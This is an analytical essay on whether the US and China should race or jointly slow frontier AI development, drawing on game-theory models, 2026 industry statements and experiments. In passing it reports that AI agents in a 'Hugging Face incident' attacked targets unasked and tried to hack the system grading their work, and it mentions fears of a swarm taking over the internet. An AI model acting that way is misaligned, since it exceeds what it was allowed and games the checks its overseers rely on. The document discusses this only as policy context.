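A government's confidence in racing should depend partly on how far ahead it is. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2025) argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in early 2025 favored cooperation, though many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at the starting line, should probably run. If both start level, they should agree to cancel the race, because the prize is not worth an even chance of death. Similarly, two countries that are equally advanced in AI and afraid of domination should find a truce more attractive than a country far ahead would.

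Their truce would not pause AI development, however. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because it would mean giving up the huge civilian benefits of frontier models. They propose that the two countries jointly run the world's best AI laboratory and split the computing power for using its models roughly equally, so that neither would get ahead of the other as AI advanced.

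Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that an AI race might have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last. That would give a leader reason to race harder. They reply that when two countries are level, the first steps gain little and the rival can match them. But this overlooks that if a small lead grows by itself, taking it early could decide the race. Roussel and colleagues find in their model that the temptation to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly equal, because cutting corners is then most likely to change who wins.

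Both findings can be true, because a close race gives each side more to gain from a truce and also more to gain from cheating on it. Evenly matched states may therefore be more willing to sign an agreement but need better inspection to keep it. Goldstein and Salib think inspection is feasible because the most powerful systems will probably need large, conspicuous industrial facilities.

### Who should stop first

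None of this gives a state reason to stop before its rival agrees to. In every row of the table, holding back alone has the lowest payoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explicitly take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, a case they consider unrealistic. Katzke and Futerman argue for a treaty with verification. Their arguments show that an informed and selfish government can prefer mutual restraint to winning the race. Such a government has reason to propose an agreement and to keep it while others do.

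A state can still take some steps alone. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on how to control AI, since no state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, while continuing to compete with it in building the weapons.

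## The case for slowing down only if rivals do too

During 2026, many people who build frontier AI came to want slower development but doubted that anyone would slow down alone. They favoured slowing down if rivals did too. A state in a trust dilemma would accept this, because it prefers mutual restraint even to racing ahead alone. But the idea's best-known proponents run companies, and they need governments to carry it out.

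### What the developers asked for

Anthropic set the most demanding conditions in June, in a report warning that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. The report said a pause would need several laboratories in several countries to stop under the same verified conditions. A halt by one company, or even by every company in the United States, would not meet that standard. News coverage such as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) nevertheless presented the report as an appeal to stop or slow down.

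"Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July, urged the American government to back an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, points out that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and that the signatories disagree with one another. People who would never agree on when to slow down could probably still agree that the tools for doing so should exist. Willison (2026) gives the number of signatories as 1,324, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei also signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

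The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also separates preparing to slow down from slowing down. Until OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer, he would have opposed forcing companies to slow, because the tools were poor and it was too early, but he still wanted governments to start preparing.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, found uneven evidence for the statement's claims. AI companies do seem to be automating their own research. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made a simple forecast that AI will do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP was less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be, and it called the term "pacing" vague.

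Under IFP's own definition, experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. IFP says that AI "paced" in this way might still improve much faster than it does today. A government could therefore join such a scheme without giving up most of the growth it hopes for, but the scheme would restrain AI less than many supporters of a pause want.

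In his September essay, Amodei moved from preparing for a slowdown to asking for one. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He believed that with current models to study, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

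His plan has three steps, each with its own conditions.

| Step | Who acts | What they do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier AI company | Gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety commitments and report incidents | The company's own decision, until governments require it |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier AI companies in democracies | Agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress" | Government support, since the law makes some coordination difficult |
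| Global coordination | The United States and other democratic governments | Try to coordinate with authoritarian governments | How far those governments will cooperate, and whether anyone can verify that they comply |

Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order, and only the last depends on China. Companies in democracies could therefore agree to slow down while Chinese companies carried on, which makes his plan less reciprocal than the approach in Anthropic's June report.

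Other industry leaders backed him within hours. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised evaluators the same access to OpenAI (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also backed him. Apart from Altman's promise on evaluators, these endorsements included few commitments.

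### Why they turned to governments

The July statement says every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position similarly. A lab that stops alone loses customers and perhaps staff, while its competitors keep building the systems it was worried about.

A government can solve this problem domestically by making all the companies in its country slow down, so that none loses its place to another. The companies would struggle to arrange this privately, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In November, Amodei proposed that Congress pass a law that includes "speed limits" meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*,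 expects such laws to have a better chance once Democrats take control of Congress in January, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

Nobody can pass a law that binds both the United States and China. The July statement calls for coordination tools, but whether these are enough depends on whether the two governments face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Good verification might be enough in a trust dilemma, but a prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties. The statement does not specify which one applies. Its signatories know their own companies' incentives well, but they have no special knowledge of how Washington or Beijing ranks the possible outcomes.

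Some Chinese developers reason the same way about slowing down alone. In a blog post that Zhang translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, writes that if he slacked off or sabotaged his company's training runs, other companies' models "would develop all the same". He feels he has no choice but to join the arms race. He also says he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI to everyone cheaply, and especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems. One researcher's post is little evidence of what Beijing wants, but it does suggest that people on both sides can dislike the race, blame it on everyone else, and still fear a truce that leaves the other side ahead.

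### Asking China to slow down while denying it chips

In the essay that asked for coordination with authoritarian governments, Amodei also urged Washington to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Under this plan, China would agree to slow down while the United States tried to slow it further. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War.

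Amodei fears an authoritarian lead in AI as well as an uncontrolled race. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also worries that AI could make repression permanent by doing the work autocrats now need people to do. In his view, a slowdown that let China overtake the United States would replace one disaster with another.

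A month earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had argued that an American lead would itself help with safety. If Chinese laboratories were close behind, American companies would feel pressure to release models without proper checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. The paper therefore recommended tighter chip controls, which it said could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It supported safety talks with China but said they were most likely to succeed when the United States had a large lead.

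Amodei's extra year or two matches the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hoped to secure. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, so a delay that long would use up the whole lead. In May, Anthropic put the actual lead at several months or more. On these figures, the democracies could delay for only part of that time on their own without losing the lead, and would need either a longer lead or Chinese cooperation for the rest. The lead may shrink more slowly than this, because Anthropic says Chinese companies keep up partly through distillation, which means using the outputs of American models to train their own, and a slower leader would give them less to copy.

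The plan is less attractive to China, which would stay in second place if both sides stopped where they are. Catalini and colleagues' formula, which defines a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, gives a rough idea of when China would accept. Suppose US capability is now 10 and China's is 8, and that US capability would reach 14 if the race continued.

| What happens | China's security if ψ = 1.5 | China's security if ψ = 0.5 |
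|---|---|---|
| Both freeze, and China stays at 8 | −7 | 3 |
| They race, and China falls further behind (10) | −11 | 3 |
| They race, and the gap stays the same (12) | −9 | 5 |
| They race, and China draws level (14) | −7 | 7 |
| They race, and China overtakes (16) | −5 | 9 |

If ψ is 0.5, China cares mainly about its own growth and never does better by accepting the freeze. If ψ is 1.5, it does better by accepting unless it expects to at least catch up. The table leaves out the shared danger of a catastrophe. Subtracting 10 points for the expected harm from every row with a race would make the freeze the better choice in every case, but a government that thinks the danger is small would subtract much less. The objection that China gains little from freezing its own disadvantage is therefore strongest if Beijing is confident of catching up and not very worried about a catastrophe.

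Anthropic's account of the chip controls suggests that such confidence would be misplaced. Its May paper cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If Beijing believed this, it might welcome a freeze before the gap grew. But the same estimate would make a freeze less attractive to Washington, which would be giving up a growing lead.

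During a pause in training, however, American companies could keep adding chips to their data centres while export controls held Chinese companies back. The United States would then have a larger advantage in computing power when training resumed. China would have to weigh that future disadvantage as well as its present one, which helps explain why Salib expects Beijing to reject a deal that leaves it permanently second.

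Easing the controls in return for a pause would give China a clearer gain. But China could resume training at any time, while the United States could not take back chips it had already sold. Selling chips in stages, as inspectors confirmed compliance, would reduce this risk but not remove it. Amodei instead wants to keep the controls. His June essay proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which the Chinese Communist Party would probably find harder to accept than a pause.

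It is also doubtful that a large American lead would make China more cooperative. The lead might give Washington leverage, as Anthropic assumes in its paper, but Goldstein and Salib argued that a truce appeals most to countries that are level, and a leader far in front has less reason to offer one. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If superintelligence were in sight, China might launch the preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. IFP recommends a milder version of Amodei's combination, in which the United States extends its lead to gain time and leverage while working with China on joint guidelines for managing risks. Such talks are easier to combine with export controls because they don't require China to stop anything.

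### Who gains from a slowdown

Many critics think the leading AI companies are asking governments to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the September essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Their suspicion is reasonable, because limiting every company's speed keeps them in their present order, and a large company can more easily pay for audits and evaluators than a small one.

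The endorsements from Altman and Musk only partly answer the charge of self-interest, since their companies also have large positions to protect. It matters more who sets the limits and whom they bind. Anthropic's June proposal for mandatory testing would apply only to models trained with computing power above a set threshold, and would include safeguards against political favouritism. IFP wants any policy to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. These details could spare small companies much of the burden, but they would not help a large company trying to catch up with Anthropic. By November, Amodei was warning against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, which was close to Karpf's view. The charge of self-interest therefore weakens the case for legal limits less than the case for letting the industry choose its own pace.

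The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) finds merit in all the other complaints it lists about the July statement, including that the signatories are naive about China. But the signatories ask only for the ability to slow down. The objection would be serious if they were promising to do so. If China refused to take part, the United States would have spent money on verification technology but could still decline to slow down. The risk is that once the tools exist, American leaders may feel political pressure to use them before China has agreed to anything.

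### What a company can stop on its own

Another complaint on the list is that the industry was asking Washington to halt work that companies could halt themselves. The July statement's argument about competitive pressure is a sound reply when the halt would be long and general, but companies are freer to take smaller steps on their own. Mowshowitz thinks that moving resources from capabilities to safety would benefit each laboratory, because all of them spend far too little on safety. If he is right, they could start without a treaty or a law.

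OpenAI took some of these smaller steps in 2026. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), it paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident. In August it said it would slow work on its new Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. It did both without waiting for competitors, so the claim that no laboratory can slow down alone is too strong. But the slowdown was brief and partial, and in early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with major gains in coding and science.

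A company can delay a release alone because it loses only some weeks of revenue, may avoid an expensive accident, and can keep developing its next model. If it halts development, its losses have no such limit, because competitors keep improving for as long as the halt lasts. Pachocki seems to have had both delays and halts in mind when he wrote, in a passage quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established". He wanted companies to start slowing down by themselves, but he also called on governments to make international coordination a top priority.

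## How much perceived danger makes a pause the better choice

A government considering a slowdown has to decide how much danger would outweigh the gains from carrying on. Several formal models quantify this. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is a foundational one, in which teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins, and the less care the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The following results assume that skill varies as widely as care can, and that each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, a race between two teams ends in disaster half the time, and a race between five teams 80 percent of the time. If everyone's skill is public, the figure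 for two teams rises to 67 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes less care to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues gave a team's own success a value of 1, a rival's success a value between 0 and 1, and a disaster a value of 0. Because they kept the value of a disaster fixed, they did not examine how bad one would have to be before a team preferred to stop. Researchers have since modeled that question, and their answers differ mainly because they define restraint differently.

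### Restraint as a normal pace

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, let two states choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. One of the two is certain to develop AGI. Four quantities decide the outcome:

- *A* is what AGI is worth to the state that develops it first.
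- *B* is what AGI is worth to the other state, which adopts it later.
- *x* is the chance that a state at the baseline pace comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- *c* is the cost of the added danger, which both states bear if either accelerates.

When its rival stays at the baseline, a state that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This improvement is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but accelerating also lowers the state's payoff by *c*. If the improvement is worth more than *c*, accelerating is the dominant strategy and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is worth less, they are in a trust dilemma.

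Suppose, as an invented example, that *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3. The edge from accelerating is then worth 0.2 × 60, or 12. The table shows one state's expected payoff for a danger below 12 and a danger above 12.

| What the states do | *c* = 5 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 | 70 |
| This state accelerates alone | 77 | 62 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |
| This state keeps to the baseline alone | 53 | 38 |

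When *c* is 5, a state gains 7 points by accelerating while its rival holds back. When *c* is 20, it loses 8 points by doing so, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

As in Tan's model, a state never gains by holding back while its rival races, because both states face the danger anyway. The last two rows are 12 points apart however large *c* is. Greater danger therefore never gives a state reason to hold back alone, but it can make the state more willing to risk holding back when it is unsure what its rival will do. A state that holds back always gives up an edge worth 12, and it avoids losing *c* only if the rival holds back too. Holding back is therefore the better bet if the rival's chance of doing so is above 12/*c*. That threshold is 60 percent when *c* is 20 and 10 percent when *c* is 120, but it never reaches zero.

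Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add danger. In the example, the added danger would have to exceed 12 points to make holding back alone worthwhile.

They also assume that both governments perceive the same level of danger. Suppose one government puts *c* at 5 and the other at 20. The first accelerates whatever the second does, and the second, if it knows this, has to accelerate too. Convincing one government of the danger may therefore achieve nothing until the other is also convinced.

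### Why the threat of retaliation weakens near AGI

Governments can revise their choices every year, which ought to help them cooperate. Players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, if they care enough about the future and do not know which round will be last. But advocates of racing point out that this cooperation depends on the threat of retaliation, which would do little to deter a state that has already won the race.

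Abraham and colleagues capture this by supposing that in each round there is a probability *p* that nobody develops AGI. The states meanwhile earn returns from ordinary AI. Call a state's return *h* if both hold back, *k* if both accelerate, and *m* if it accelerates alone. Let both states hold back until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. Rearranged, the condition for cooperation to last is:

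*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*h* − *k*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*m* − *k*)

The left side is what a state loses by ending cooperation, both the shared cost it incurs and the better returns from mutual restraint it gives up. The right side is what the state gains from a one-round head start.

The prisoner's dilemma from the table, with *c* at 5, gives an example when *h* is 2, *k* is 1 and *m* is 3. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 14 and the right side is 3, so the threat of retaliation works. If the chance is 80 percent, the left side is 5.25 and the right side is 10, so the threat fails. It starts to fail at about 43 percent. Retaliation therefore stops protecting an agreement when AGI looks close, which is when a pause would matter most. Abraham and colleagues keep this chance, *p*, constant. If states expected AGI to become likelier each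 year, they could foresee when the threat would fail, and each might be tempted to break the agreement before then.

The example also assumes that mutual restraint earns more than mutual acceleration in the meantime, which is doubtful when both states are eager to sell and use the technology. If *h* is 1 and *k* is 2, the condition fails even when AGI has only a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. Both states would then gain from going back to racing, so neither could use it as a threat.

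### When a catastrophe costs more than defeat

Roussel and colleagues, at KU Leuven, treat the size of a catastrophe and its probability separately. They also let a state that pauses reduce the danger by itself. Their model of a race to superintelligence has five quantities:

- *s* is the level of safety. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.
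- *W* is the winner's advantage. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser, so *W* = 1 leaves the loser with nothing.
- *C* is the cost of a catastrophe to each state, measured against the value of a safe victory.
- Δ (delta) is the leader's advantage in capability.
- σ (sigma) is uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a capability advantage settles who wins.

Cutting corners gives a racing state a boost of 1 − *s*, or 0.15, over a pausing rival. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/σ)), where *d* is its advantage, including any boost. For two equally capable states, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, *d* is 0 if both choose the same policy, and each has a 50 percent chance. If only one races, its *d*/σ is 1.5, so it has an 82 percent chance and its pausing rival has an 18 percent chance.

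These probabilities give the four expected payoffs:

| What the states do | One state's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 0.6949 − 0.1226*C* |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |
| It pauses alone | 0.1824 − 0.1226*C* |

A government would join a rival's pause if it thought a catastrophe more than 1.6 times as bad as victory was good (*C* > 1.6), because the value of pausing, 0.5, would then exceed the value of racing, 0.6949 − 0.1226*C*. If the rival raced, the government would pause alone only if it thought a catastrophe about nine times as bad as victory was good (*C* > 8.9), because the value of pausing, 0.1824 − 0.1226*C*, would otherwise not exceed the value of racing, 0.425 − 0.15*C*.

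The second threshold is so much higher because pausing alone cuts the state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent but cuts the chance of a catastrophe only from 15 to 12.3 percent. The risk of a catastrophe falls so little because the rival is still racing and will now probably win.

The general formulas make it easy to see what else matters. If *L* is a state's chance of losing when both sides choose the same policy, it pauses beside a pausing rival when

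*C* ≥ *WL*(1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ))/(1 − *s*) − 1

and it pauses beside a racing rival when

*C* ≥ *sWL*(e^((1 − *s*)/σ) − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last three rows keep the boost from racing at 0.15 and change only the danger.

| Assumption | Lowest *C* for pausing with the rival | Lowest *C* for pausing alone |
|---|---|---|
| As above, with a 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
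| The loser keeps 30% of the prize (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice the uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| A 1% risk | 38 | 171 |
| A 5% risk | 6.8 | 32 |
| A 30% risk | 0.3 | 3.1 |

The perceived probability of a catastrophe affects the thresholds more than any other factor in the table. A government that puts the risk at 1 percent will join even a mutual pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 38 times as bad as victory would be good. Governments that would consider losing their country far worse than losing a race still don't pause, perhaps because they don't think losing their country is likely.

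A lead also changes how much perceived danger makes a pause the better choice. Suppose the lead, Δ, is 0.2 and *C* is 2, with the other assumptions as in the first row. The leader then has an 88 percent chance of winning if both sides choose the same policy. It would join a follower's pause at any positive *C*, and it would pause alone if *C* were above 1.4. The follower would join the leader's pause only if *C* were above 3.6. At a *C* of 2, the leader therefore pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader is willing to do this because its lead of 0.2 is larger than the follower's boost of 0.15, which leaves it with a 62 percent chance of winning. By racing, the follower raises its chance from 12 to 38 percent. The chance of a catastrophe is 5.7 percent, compared with 15 percent if both had raced.

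This is the best formal support for a leader that wants to slow down alone, but it is hard to apply because nobody has worked out how many months of progress or how many chips a Δ of 0.2 represents.

### Where the 15 percent comes from

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes of that severity. In an older survey, the estimated combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. The 15 percent figure is a judgment that falls between these results, and Roussel and colleagues warn that the surveys are uncertain.

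Such figures are also hard to use here because the surveys asked about the danger of advanced AI in general, however carefully anyone builds it. Roussel and colleagues instead attribute all the danger to racing and assume that a state that pauses first will then build superintelligence with no risk. If careful development still carried a 10 percent risk, a pause would cut a 15 percent risk by only 5 points, and the case for it would be much weaker.

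The original formulas also tie the danger of racing to its speed, because they use 1 − *s* for both. If the risk doubles to 30 percent, the boost doubles too, and the threshold for pausing alone rises from 8.9 to 21. A government that learned only that racing was more dangerous should become more willing to pause alone, as the last row of the table shows.

Other modellers start from far higher figures. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe for development at full speed, and 25 percent as a lower case. The higher number comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents it as an illustration, not an estimate. A government could find published models based on figures anywhere from 15 to 75 percent, and its conclusion would depend largely on which one it picked.

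### Keeping level with safety research

The choice so far has been between two speeds. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed whenever they like, from 0 for a pause to 1 for a race. Safety research advances at its own speed *g*, between 0 and 1, and a firm that advances at the same speed is pacing. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm moves ahead of safety research. If it does, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the danger may grow as it gets further ahead.

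Let α (alpha) be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β (beta) the smaller rate at which it shrinks with the rival's. Let λ (lambda) measure the danger, as the constant rate of disaster that would make racing just as unattractive as the actual, changing danger does. There are then three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium. Both firms would rather race together than pace together, so there is no dilemma for an agreement to solve.
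- If λ lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, either racing or pacing can last. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, only pacing lasts. The danger is now so great that a leader gains by slowing down even while its rival races.

If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises *g* to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. With danger held at 0.3, racing would be the only outcome in the first case and pacing the only outcome in the second. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint more attractive, because a firm gives up less speed by keeping level with that research.

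Fudenberg and Koh write about firms and say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. In a disaster, the firms in their model lose only their future profits, but a government might also count the deaths of its citizens. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted wider losses, so the paper's cutoffs are probably too high for states that take the danger seriously.

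### How much secrecy an agreement can survive

The three cases assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately, but a company can use a new model in-house for months before anyone outside hears of it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a firm discovers its rival's progress. The delay makes no difference when the danger is very low, because nobody paces anyway, or very high, because pacing is worthwhile regardless. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

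An agreement can survive much more secrecy when the danger is high. With the profit figures above, *g* at 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant danger of 0.9, pacing survives a detection delay of up to 0.61 units of time. If the danger is 0.6, the limit is 0.09. The units are arbitrary, but when the danger falls by a third, the tolerable delay falls by more than four-fifths. Moderately worried governments therefore need much quicker detection than very worried ones.

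Distrust has a similar effect. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop once and never restart. When risk is high, each wants to stop if the other does. But both can keep racing until disaster if news of a stop travels slowly, or if each suspects that the other is the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster news can lead each firm to wait until it sees the other stop. Both become willing to stop immediately only when news travels even faster.

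Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but they modelled a different kind of information from Fudenberg and Koh. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are and then choose once how much care to take, so a team that finds itself in a close race takes less care. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see whether a rival has slowed down and respond to it. A government might therefore welcome inspections that show whether a rival is keeping to a limit, but still prefer not to publish how close the two sides are.

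Gan's model has two states and measures secrecy in months. A follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted, partly because it would run out of the leader's discoveries to copy. But during an agreed pause both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret project could close the same gap in less and less time. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. In Gan's example, deterring a cheat costs more than the agreement is worth once the time to respond drops below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

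The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, longer than any of these. Gan's dates depend on illustrative inputs and should not be taken literally, but the mechanism is plausible. A pause on training that doesn't limit chip production becomes harder to keep the longer it lasts.

### What the models count as restraint

None of these models describes a world in which nobody builds the dangerous system. For Abraham and colleagues, restraint means developing at a normal speed, and AGI still arrives, so a *c* of 20 in their example is a reason not to cut corners but not a reason to pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, someone still wins after both states pause, and a state that pauses alone can win too. If pausing meant giving up any chance of victory, a racing rival would be certain to win, and pausing alone at parity would be worth −0.15*C*. Joining the race would be worth 0.425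 − 0.15*C*, which is higher however bad the catastrophe, so pausing alone would never be justified. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms never stop advancing for long. These models therefore support pacing, or a short pause, better than an open-ended ban.

The models also differ on whether one state's restraint makes anyone safer, so they lead to different conclusions about pausing alone. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the danger is the same whether one state accelerates or both do, so pausing alone is futile however great the danger is. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on who wins, so pausing alone helps to the extent that the pausing state might still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the more advanced firm, so only that firm can reduce it.

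A large prize can keep a race going even when the competitors expect it to end badly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize under the same 75 percent risk. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts. A rule that bound all three would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 percent. Each laboratory races partly because it bears only its own share of the harm, but the prize matters more. Removing only the contest for the prize would close over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and following the rule. This suggests that reducing what the winner gains could encourage restraint more than warning competitors about a danger they already know.

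### How people and language models play

The models assume players who calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an experiment with real people. Participants recruited online each played a company racing one rival for at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player won 50 in a tie, but a winner then risked losing everything. The probability of that loss was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe.

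In a race of average length, two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe can expect 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent, and 7 if it is 90 percent. The experimenters therefore predicted less unsafe play at 90 percent than at 60. Among the 338 people in the analysis, they found no significant difference between the two. People's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict how they played either.

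The rival's last move mattered more. When the race was level, players who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe play if their rival had just played unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. The experimenters looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need testing in a new experiment.

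If governments behave in the same way, evidence that a rival is holding back may do more to slow them than evidence of danger. But the experiment leaves out shared risk, the feature that matters most in the models. A player who finished second faced no risk, whereas a state that lost a race to superintelligence would suffer any catastrophe along with the winner. The risk also built up slowly. Even in the most dangerous group, one unsafe move in nine rounds carried only a 10 percent risk and could win the whole prize.

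In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models. In an evolutionary model of the game, where successful strategies spread, unsafe play drops from 98 percent to 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, but people showed no such drop.

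It is unclear whether the language models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same game with a different story.

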